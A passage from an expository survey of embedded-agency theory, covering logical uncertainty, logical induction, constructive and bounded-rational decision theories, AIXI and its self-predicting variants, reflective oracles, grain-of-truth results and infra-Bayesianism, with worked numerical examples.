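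*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from the usual kind with the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and then we have to look at the coin to find out. Or we may know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it. We can then reduce our uncertainty just by thinking, which probability theory doesn't allow for.

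An embedded agent always has some uncertainty of the second kind, because its computing time is limited and even unlimited time wouldn't settle every question. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually halts. If one could, we could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will halt, and then does the opposite. The robot can create the same difficulty for itself by predicting which corridor it will take and then taking the other one.

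The robot can't avoid this problem by aiming only for coherent credences, because coherence also takes computation. To keep its credence in B at least as high as its credence in A whenever A implies B, it has to find out which propositions imply which. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that we can't expect estimates made with bounded resources to obey the laws of probability. The statistician I. J. Good called such estimates "dynamic probabilities".

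### Enlarging the set of possibilities

The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that a proposition should count as possible for a person if she doesn't know it to be false. The robot then has ten possibilities for the digit. Since it knows that exactly one is true, its ten credences must add up to 1, but none of them has to be 0 or 1. The Dutch book argument still applies if the bookie knows no more than the robot does.

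Daniel Garber made a related proposal in 1983 to explain how evidence that is already known can support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. The explanation counted strongly in the theory's favour, but an agent that is already certain of the anomaly can't raise its credence in anything by conditionalizing on it. Garber's answer is that people learned that the theory implies the anomaly. He treats "A implies B" as a further proposition that an agent can be unsure of, with a rule that B must be true if A and "A implies B" both are. Suppose an agent's credence in the theory is 0.2, and it gives "the theory implies the anomaly" a credence of 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. On learning that the implication holds, it should raise its credence in the theory to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24) = 1/3.

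Garber's agent must still recognise every truth that depends only on the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and the number of cases to check can double with each new proposition. In Haim Gaifman's less demanding account, the agent has credences in a limited collection of sentences, and these credences have to respect only the logical relations that the agent can establish with its own resources.

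These proposals keep the classical theorems by applying them to the agent's own list of possibilities. They permit the agent to assign a credence of 0.1 to each digit, but they also permit it to assign 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the laws of probability until the agent has found a proof does not settle what its probabilities should be before then.

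### Choosing among programs

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) describe an agent that ranks programs such as "if the lift is working, take the short corridor, otherwise take the long one". Each program combines basic actions with tests, which are sentences that the agent may regard as true or false. The agent also has a theory, a list of sentences that it takes for granted. Savage's theorem takes the states and consequences as given, whereas this one constructs them from the agent's theory and its ranking of programs.

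States constructed in this way reflect how the agent sees the problem. In a well-known experiment, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 18% preferred radiation when the researchers described the results in terms of survival, and 44% did when the researchers gave the same figures as deaths. Blume and colleagues can represent a person whose choice changes with the description as maximizing expected utility both times. Her theory doesn't include the sentence "90 out of 100 survive if and only if 10 out of 100 die", so the two descriptions are different tests for her.

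The main axiom is called cancellation. Take two programs about the digit of π:

- X: if the digit is 7, take the long corridor, otherwise take the short one.
- Y: if the digit is 7, take the short corridor, otherwise take the long one.

Whatever the digit is, one of X and Y leads to the long corridor and the other to the short one, so together they lead to the same two corridors as the programs "take the long corridor" and "take the short corridor". If the robot finds X at least as good as "take the long corridor", it must therefore find "take the short corridor" at least as good as Y. Cancellation applies the same reasoning to lists of programs of any length.

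Blume and colleagues prove that complete preferences satisfy cancellation exactly when they match a ranking by expected utility for some choice of states, consequences, probabilities and utilities. If the preferences are incomplete, a slightly stronger axiom yields a set of probability and utility functions, and one program is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under all of them. The theorem applies to a finite list of programs that the agent could actually run, so it doesn't require infinitely many states or impossible acts.

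However, the theorem determines very little about the agent's credences. Suppose the robot ranks the long corridor first, then Y, then X, then the short corridor. Any credence below 1/2 that the digit is 7 fits this ranking, so we can't tell whether the credence is 0.1 or 0.4. If we allow programs that randomize, each program's expected utility is unique except for the zero point and unit, but we can still change the credences by describing the consequences differently. Blume and colleagues accept that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theorem justifies the choice of consequences.

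So far, the agent still has to be indifferent between programs that truth-functional logic and its theory imply are equivalent. Deciding whether a sentence is consistent with the theory is NP-complete, so every known general method can take exponentially long. To remove this requirement, Blume and colleagues let programs use only tests from a finite list, and let a state be any assignment of "true" and "false" to those tests. A test and its negation can then both be true in the same state. The theorem still holds, with almost the same proof.

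This version no longer supports probabilism. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.1 to a state in which only "the digit is 7" is true, 0.8 to one in which only "the digit is not 7" is true, and 0.1 to one in which both are true. The probabilities of the states add up to 1, but the robot's credences in the two sentences are 0.2 and 0.9, which add up to 1.1. It is also unclear why an agent that misses some logical consequences of its beliefs should satisfy cancellation. Blume and colleagues reply that an agent which maximizes expected utility, given its own probabilities and utilities, will satisfy the axiom even if it has never heard of it. That is true, but it doesn't give other agents a reason to maximize expected utility.

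### Measuring incoherent credences

Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, recovers a unique set of credences without assuming that they are probabilities. The method comes from Ramsey and uses gambles with two outcomes:

1. Find a proposition for which the agent doesn't care whether it wins the better outcome if the proposition is true or if it is false. The agent's credence in this proposition must be 1/2.
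2. Use gambles on such propositions to compare differences in utility. If "A if heads, D if tails" is at least as good as "B if heads, C if tails", the step from B up to A is worth at least as much as the step from D up to C. With enough comparisons of this kind, the utilities are fixed except for their zero point and unit.
3. For any other proposition, find the utility of a gamble that yields a good outcome if it is true and a bad one if it is false. The credence is the gamble's position between the two outcomes, (U(gamble) − U(bad))/(U(good) − U(bad)).

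If the robot's utility is 1 for a charge, 0 for no charge and 0.1 for "a charge if the digit is 7", its credence that the digit is 7 is 0.1. The calculation never uses the logical relations between different gambles, so it works even if the digit cannot be 7. In Elliott's own example, an agent values a gamble on P at 0.75 and a gamble on "P or Q" at 0.25. Its credence is therefore higher in P than in "P or Q", although "P or Q" is true whenever P is.

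The theorem imposes only two constraints on how credences fit together. An agent's credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, and it must have equal credences in propositions it believes to be equivalent. The agent also has to maximize expected utility for these gambles, but not in general.

The assumptions about the gambles are still demanding. The agent must be able to compare all of them, must be neutral about risk, and must place a gamble on a given proposition at the same relative position whatever the prizes. For every outcome there must be an equally good one that includes heads, and another that includes tails. We also have to know at the outset which propositions the agent has credences in. The theorem allows incoherence, which is an advantage for Elliott's purpose of describing the beliefs of ordinary people. But the robot can't use the theorem to decide whether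 0.1 is a better credence than 0.9.

### A market in unproved sentences

Logical induction does favour 0.1, at least in the long run. In de Finetti's argument, the bookie can win by knowing a single logical fact that the agent doesn't. Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells had both called for a weaker condition, and Garrabrant and colleagues provide one by limiting the bookie to betting strategies that a computer can work out in a reasonable time.

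*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, like de Finetti's ticket. Every day the reasoner publishes a price for each sentence and must buy and sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process produces theorems. For example, by day *n* it may have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

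A trader is a program that writes a strategy each day for turning the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. The time it takes to write its strategy for day *n* must be polynomial in *n*, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in what it buys or sells.

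We calculate a trader's net worth on day *n* under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent, by truth-functional logic alone, with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader might lose everything it has paid. After that, each share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit, while its risk was limited to what it spent before the theorem appeared.

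A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each. Once "A or B" is on the list, every remaining assignment of truth values makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. They begin with a single trader and look for prices at which it can't make money. To find them, they consider an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Since the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment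 leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the only orders the trader can have are to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and it can't profit from either.

Continuity is essential because de Finetti's bookie, who could switch abruptly from buying to selling, could profit at every price from a proposition that was true only when its price was low. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must have a price in between at which it does neither.

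The next step combines all the traders into one. The construction makes versions of each trader with different budgets, scales back their trades so that no version can lose more than its budget, and adds up the results with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total possible loss finite. Each day it brings in more traders and sets prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, and the amounts it might still gain shrink fast enough that their total is finite.

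For example, suppose two traders bet on a sentence about a digit of π. At price *p*, one wants to buy 4 × (0.1 − *p*) shares and the other 0.6 − *p*, where a negative number means selling. Their orders add up to 1 − 5*p*, so they cancel at a price of 0.2, and the first trader sells 0.4 shares to the second. If only a tenth of such sentences are true, the second trader loses 4 cents a day on average. Eventually its budget limits how much it can trade, and the price falls towards 0.1.

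No trader exploits the market, because the prices prevent the combined trader from gaining without limit. If a trader did exploit the market, some version of it would have a large enough budget to carry out its strategy in full, and its gains would grow without limit. Since the other traders' losses are limited, the combined trader's gains would also grow without limit.

### What logical inductors learn

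Most of the guarantees hold because a trader could exploit the market if they failed. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.5, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price converges to a limit. If the limiting prices violated the probability axioms, a trader could profit from them as de Finetti's bookie does. The limiting prices therefore form a coherent probability function, although the prices on any given day may not.

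More surprisingly, the prices become accurate before the proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and there is no general proof that it always does so. The sentence "on input *n*, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take a very long time to check. A logical inductor still learns to give the *n*th sentence a probability close to 1 by day *n*. Otherwise a trader could keep making money by buying these sentences at low prices and waiting for the proofs. Similarly, if a quickly computable sequence contains only programs that halt, a logical inductor learns to expect them to halt. It can't solve the halting problem, but if the programs in such a sequence never halt, it learns not to expect them to halt within any computable time limit.

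Logical inductors learn frequencies when there is no pattern to find. For example, if no quick method can predict the digits of π, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day *n* to "the *n*th digit is 7" approaches 10%. This result is the best justification so far for the robot's credence. An agent that kept pricing a $1 bet on 7 at 20 cents, or at 5 cents, would lose unlimited money to a simple trader.

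Logical inductors also learn their own current probabilities to within a shrinking margin, as the last section described. They satisfy approximate versions of van Fraassen's Reflection principle, so today's probability for a sentence is close to the value that the inductor expects it to have later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* explains why this isn't enough for an inductor to trust its later probabilities. An inductor with a probability of 0.5 could expect to become certain of the sentence if it is false and certain of its negation if it is true, and the average would still be 0.5. A further theorem rules this out. Roughly, on the supposition that its later probability for a sentence will be above 0.8, the inductor now gives the sentence a probability of at least 0.8. The supposition has to be slightly blurred because of sentences like "my later probability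 for this sentence will be below 0.8". On the exact supposition that its later probability will be above 0.8, the inductor would know that this sentence is false.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these results concern the long run. A trader counts as exploiting the market only if its gains are unlimited, so changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the criterion is met. The robot could have a credence of 0.9 that digit 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7 for the next thousand years and still be a logical inductor. For that one sentence, the criterion guarantees only that the price will eventually approach 0 or 1. The 10% figure applies to an infinite sequence of digits, and the theorems give poor bounds on how soon the price gets close to it.

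The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It spreads its computation over all sentences instead of focusing on those that matter to a decision. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do and no estimate of how much computation a given task needs.

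No such algorithm can meet every reasonable requirement. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that as an agent checks more and more instances of a true generalization about numbers, its credence in the generalization should approach 1. No computable method can meet this requirement and also produce coherent beliefs in the limit. It is also unclear whether logical inductors give sensible answers about what would follow from something false. The agent in the five-and-ten problem needs such answers.

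### A button that can wait for ever

Logical induction deals with beliefs, but limited computation also affects utilities. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, a rational agent has a utility function on worlds, and a program can compute that function to any desired accuracy.

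The last condition rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write a history as a string of 0s with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button. A program can read the string and output 10 when it reaches a 1. But if the string contains only 0s, the program can never establish that the value is −10, because however many 0s it has read, a 1 could still come later.

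Demski instead gives up utilities for whole worlds and assigns values directly to propositions, as Jeffrey does. Bolker's atomless algebra suits this because it contains no complete descriptions of the world. The agent then needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 of first pressing it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. The expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days they are 1/5 and −6. Each calculation is easy, although no program can compute the utility of every complete history. The agent can also see that pressing the button now is worth 10, so it would press it at once.

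Demski would go further and use logical induction, so that the agent can revise its expectations in any way that efficient traders can't exploit. But he acknowledges that if such an agent benefits from waiting to press a button, it might wait forever. Each day it could believe that it will press the button eventually, and no finite amount of evidence would refute that belief.

A reviewer commenting beneath the essay agrees that agents shouldn't have to define their preferences in terms of fundamental physics, since they would need new preferences whenever their theory of physics changed. But the reviewer thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how the agent revises the propositions' desirabilities after new observations, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The reviewer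 also doubts that we need uncomputable utilities, and regards infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents inside their world, as evidence that we can solve the problem about physics without giving up utility functions.

The review's strongest objection is that working with propositions doesn't always make the calculation possible. Suppose someone picks a program at random by tossing coins, and the button goes down on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. We can compute the probability of any finite stretch of the history. But the probability that the button ever goes down is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, and no program can compute it. An agent could find ever higher lower bounds by running more and more programs, but it would never know how close they were to the true value.

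In a later comment, Demski says he had combined three independent points: we can define beliefs on events without worlds, we can do the same for utilities, and uncomputable utility functions then seem less strange. The objection affects only the third point, which matters least to an agent like the robot, since the robot will wear out after a finite time. The robot may still take too long to compute a utility that a program can compute in principle.

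### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) develops a theory of choice that does not assume logical omniscience. The paper points out that this assumption is unrealistic and can lead to contradictions when an agent's environment contains a description of the agent. Games are the most familiar case, because each player is part of the environment that the others try to predict.

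"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" describes an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which recommends options and predicts their rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those whose recommendations earn the high rewards they predict. Suppose that on day *n* the agent can take either 20 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the *n*th digit of π is 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of $1. The agent tests this hypothesis on many days, finds that the tickets pay only about 10 cents on average, and stops relying on it. Another hypothesis recommends the 20 cents and correctly predicts that reward. The agent therefore learns to take the 20 cents without needing a credence about any digit.

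The same idea helps with the five-and-ten problem. The agent will test a hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises $10, and it will find that the promise was true. The misleading proof that the bill is worth nothing can't prevent this. However, the agent learns what an option is worth by trying it, so the theory shares the drawbacks of exploration. For example, a robot can't test the stairs infinitely often.

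Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for interactions between several such agents. In game theory, a folk theorem shows that players can settle into a wide range of outcomes, so being rational in this sense doesn't determine how two agents will treat each other. The theory also isn't a representation theorem. It takes the rewards as given and evaluates the agent by its record over an endless series of choices, whereas Savage and Bolker derived the agent's values from its preferences at a single time.

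## Mathematical models of agents inside their environment

Representation theorems assume an agent that satisfies certain axioms, but they don't show that an agent inside its world could satisfy them. We can settle that question with an explicit model. We define a world and an agent mathematically, then try to prove that the agent has the properties we want, such as accurate beliefs about other agents that are trying to predict it. If the definitions contradict each other, as they did for the coherent agent with full introspection, no such agent exists.

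### AIXI and realizability

Most of these models modify AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history so far and the latest action. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Each starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long starts at 1/1,024. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture of environments.

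AIXI keeps acts separate from states, as Savage did. It has no credences about its own actions, and its computing power is unlimited.

In return, such a mixture learns quickly. Meulemans and colleagues describe a bound on its expected total prediction error over all time. On a standard logarithmic measure, the bound is ln(1/w), where w is the true environment's starting weight. For w = 1/1,024, the bound is about 6.9. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

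The bound depends on realizability, the requirement that the true environment be among the agent's hypotheses. Without it, the agent's beliefs may never converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but a robot considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or that it lands heads 40% of the time. The robot will become more than 99% sure of one hypothesis, then more than 99% sure of the other, and keep switching forever.

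AIXI fails to meet the requirement when its environment contains another AIXI, because that environment is not among its hypotheses. To choose an action, AIXI has to determine which expected reward is largest, and lower bounds on the rewards aren't enough to do that. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, and so is an environment that contains an AIXI. Adding the missing environments to the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the first agent adds the second agent's policy, its own best policy may change. The second agent then has to add that new policy, which may change its own policy in turn.

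The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem in 1993 and called the requirement a grain of truth. A solution is a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small example from Kalai and Lehrer, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed day or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects permanently. A player who expects the other to start defecting on day 10 may do best to start on day 9, and that strategy is also in the class. The class contains a grain of truth, but it covers only one game, whose rules both players know.

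### Actions as evidence about a hidden state

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, take a first step away from AIXI by giving the environment a hidden state that may influence the agent's actions as well as its percepts. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the hidden state includes the contents of the opaque box, which are correlated with the agent's choice. Savage's theory needs a probability for each percept given each act. Everitt and colleagues point out that the model doesn't determine which probability to use, because the agent could either treat its act as evidence about the hidden state or ignore that evidence.

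Earlier work had compared these options only for single choices. In a series of choices, there are three ways to weight the hidden states when predicting the next percept:

- Action-evidential: use the probability of each hidden state given the history and the next action.
- Policy-evidential: use its probability given the history and everything the agent plans to do, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.
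- Causal: use its probability given the history alone. Here it makes no difference whether we consider the next action or the whole plan, because interventions on later actions provide no evidence about the next percept.

The policy-evidential and action-evidential agents differ in a case about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay to see a doctor, who can remove the parasite. Otherwise, it may meet a kitten and decide whether to pet it. Suppose that half of all people have the parasite, that 80% of them would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of other people, and that the agent has an even chance of meeting a kitten. A plan not to pet the kitten fits the behavior of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of infected people and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the others. A policy-evidential agent with this plan therefore lowers its credence that it is infected from 0.5 to 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 before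 any kitten appears. An action-evidential agent doesn't change its credence until it meets a kitten.

Everitt and colleagues programmed all three theories and ran them on five problems. One is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can buy a contract for $300,000 before the predictor makes its prediction. The contract fines the agent $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In another version, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing.

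| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| With a contract | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| With a chance to look | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Kitten and doctor | Sees doctor, doesn't pet | No doctor, doesn't pet | Sees doctor, pets |

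They judge the theories by which agent ends up with the most utility. They count taking one box and petting the kitten as the winning choices, and conclude that no theory wins in every problem. But these two verdicts rest on different comparisons. Taking one box wins if we compare average outcomes, since people who take one box are richer on average than people who take both. By that measure, not petting also wins, because people who don't pet kittens are healthier on average. Petting wins only if we compare people with the same infection status, and if we likewise compare people whose boxes have the same contents, taking both boxes wins.

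Everitt and colleagues drop the separation between acts and states, and require the agent to have credences about its own acts. The agent must assign every action a positive probability so that it can condition on that action. But its actual policy is deterministic, so its model of itself is slightly wrong. Everitt and colleagues otherwise assume that the agent already has an accurate model of its environment.

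The modeller also has to decide which uncertainty belongs to the hidden state and which is chance in the environment. Moving uncertainty from one to the other can change what the causal agent does, even if the probabilities of actions and percepts stay the same. There is no general rule for where to put it. Joyce's theorem left a similar gap, since it didn't determine what an agent should hold fixed when it supposes that it acts differently. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their agents don't model themselves as part of the environment. In particular, the causal diagram omits the logical connection between an agent and an opponent that runs the same program.

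### Oracles that answer at random

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If the second could predict that the first will play heads, it would play tails, but the first would predict this and play tails too. If each tried to predict the other by running its program, neither would ever finish.

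*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by giving every program access to the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Each query specifies a program and a fraction *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability that the program outputs 1 is higher than *p*, and no if it is lower. If they are equal, it may answer at random. The program specified in the query may itself query the oracle.

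A program can query an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the program would always output 1. At exactly 1/2, the oracle can answer yes half the time, and the program then outputs 1 half the time, as required. Christiano's agent with a credence of exactly 1/2 in the sentence L avoids contradiction in much the same way. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently, provided the programs are certain to halt with an output of 0 or 1.

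An agent can use this oracle to maximize expected utility without simulating any agent. We write a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2. If action 0 brings $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 brings $15, with a utility of 0.75, the probability is (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20. This still works if the environment contains other agents that use the same method.

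When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is an oracle that makes the agents play it. Each player is treated like any other program in the environment, so the model doesn't need the list of players that classical game theory requires.

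This construction shows that agents can know the probabilities of each other's choices and still maximize expected utility, which deterministic programs in matching pennies cannot do. But Fallenstein and colleagues assume that each agent has a program that computes what would happen if it took each action. This assumption avoids the five-and-ten problem instead of solving it, because the agent doesn't need to prove what would happen if it took the $10 bill. Their agents follow causal decision theory, so identical twins in the prisoner's dilemma both defect.

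### Learning about other learners

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used these oracles in 2016 to address the grain-of-truth problem, and Wyeth and colleagues completed and extended the solution. Their class contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable strategies and best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. An agent can therefore have a correct hypothesis about opponents as sophisticated as itself.

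Bayesian players with such priors who know the game and repeat it forever come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. Bayesian planning isn't enough if they don't know the game, because an agent may believe that any departure from its habits would be disastrous, and so never test that belief. Wyeth and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence in it, and acts for a while as if it were true. They prove that some strategies of this kind work in every computable game, meaning that for any margin, however small, the probability that a player's policy comes within that margin of the best response to the others approaches 1 over time.

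These strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although the program can never determine how close its latest guess is. This is a better result than anyone has proved for AIXI itself. It would not help the delivery robot much, because the robot can't wait for an unknown number of guesses before choosing a corridor. Thompson sampling also explores, so the robot might try the stairs if one of its hypotheses recommends them.

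The theorem restores the correct hypothesis but keeps the rest of AIXI's framework. Each agent's environment includes the other players but not the agent itself.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own world is to have it predict actions and percepts together, as one sequence that a single program might produce. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. It has credences about its own acts and treats each act as evidence, as in action-evidential decision theory. Suppose the robot has two equally weighted hypotheses. In one, it takes the long corridor 90% of the time and the technician has left a fresh battery there. In the other, it takes the long corridor 10% of the time and the battery is in the short one. When the robot supposes that it takes the long corridor, its credence that the battery is there rises from 0.5 to 0.9. AIXI, which updates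 only on percepts, would stay at 0.5.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than the programs it considers as hypotheses, so none of them correctly describes the process that produces its actions. Wyeth and Hutter deal with this by considering the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

They find that joint AIXI can fail in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept is a copy of the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the next percept being a copy does not converge to 1. Standard AIXI learns this environment whatever the actions are, because one of its hypotheses is that each percept is a copy, and that hypothesis never loses weight.

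They also find that normalization is a partial remedy. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Normalization divides each probability by the total. If the agent gives 0.6 to a copy and 0.002 to the opposite percept, normalizing raises the first figure to 0.6/0.602, or about 0.997. With this change, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, as long as the history never ends. So in the copying environment, the agent had assigned the missing probability to the history stopping, not to the wrong percept.

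It is still unknown whether the remedy extends to environments that involve chance. The negative result also does not establish how joint AIXI would behave in practice, because the harmful sequences are uncomputable and joint AIXI might never choose one. But the result rules out a proof that joint AIXI learns simple environments under all circumstances. Such a proof was easy for AIXI because AIXI is separate from its environment.

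AIXI's definition also assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. Everitt and colleagues accept that an environment might modify the program of an agent inside it, so that the agent doesn't act as it planned, but they study only the planning. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the environment's memory, so the environment could change it in any way. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

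### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues also have the agent predict actions and percepts together, but they aim to restore the correct hypothesis to the set the agent considers. Their agents have credences about universes. A universe is a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent's behaviour as well as everything else. The agent updates its credences on both its actions and its percepts. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, treating its actions as evidence about which universe it is in.

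This requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every action a positive probability after every history. If it also has a grain of truth, its predictions of its own actions and of its surroundings both converge to the true probabilities. The grain of truth is harder to obtain than it was for AIXI, because the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior. Changing the prior to include the true universe can therefore change what the true universe is.

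If the agent's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. It behaves differently when it thinks that others may resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. In each round, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round.

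Let *c* be an agent's credence that the other player is its copy, and *q* the probability that an independent player would cooperate. If the agent cooperates, its expected payoff is 2 × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*). If it defects, its expected payoff is 1 + 2(1 − *c*)*q*. The difference is 2*c* − 1, so it cooperates when *c* is above 1/2.

Every matching choice raises *c*, because a copy always makes the same choice and an independent player only sometimes does. Suppose *c* starts at 0.1, and an independent player would defect throughout the first *k* rounds with probability 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ. Both agents defect in the first four rounds, and *c* rises to about 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and then 0.504. Since *c* is now above 1/2, both cooperate from the fifth round on. But if *c* starts below about 0.048, it never reaches 1/2 and they defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the starting credence should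 be high because a universe with two copies of one program is simpler, with a description about half as long as that of a universe with two different programs of the same size.

Their main result about repeated games is that such agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Both cooperation and defection can satisfy this definition. The agents may never test their beliefs about actions they don't take. If we extend the definition to agents that don't know their rewards in advance, as Meulemans and colleagues later do, the agent that takes the $5 in the five-and-ten problem would satisfy it, since nothing that agent sees contradicts its belief about the $10 bill. They also define a version of the equilibrium in which everyone agrees on what an unexpected action would indicate,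 but this agreement has to come from outside the model.

Meulemans and colleagues construct a new kind of oracle to show that agents with a grain of truth exist. It answers questions about the predictions of a mixture of all programs that can consult the oracle, and again may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. They prove that such an oracle exists and that the mixture learns to predict every universe in its class. But before producing each bit of output, a program must fix a limit on the number of questions it will ask. The agents can so plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and they estimate what comes later from predictions of their own behaviour.

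Reflective oracles allow unlimited planning and agents with different priors. But when a program might never halt, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability to outputs arbitrarily, which distorts the preference for simple hypotheses. With either oracle, the agent gains a correct hypothesis and credences about its own acts, but the oracle is uncomputable.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

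Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators, relaxes realizability. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is correct if the true distribution belongs to the set. It can therefore describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent evaluates each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set.

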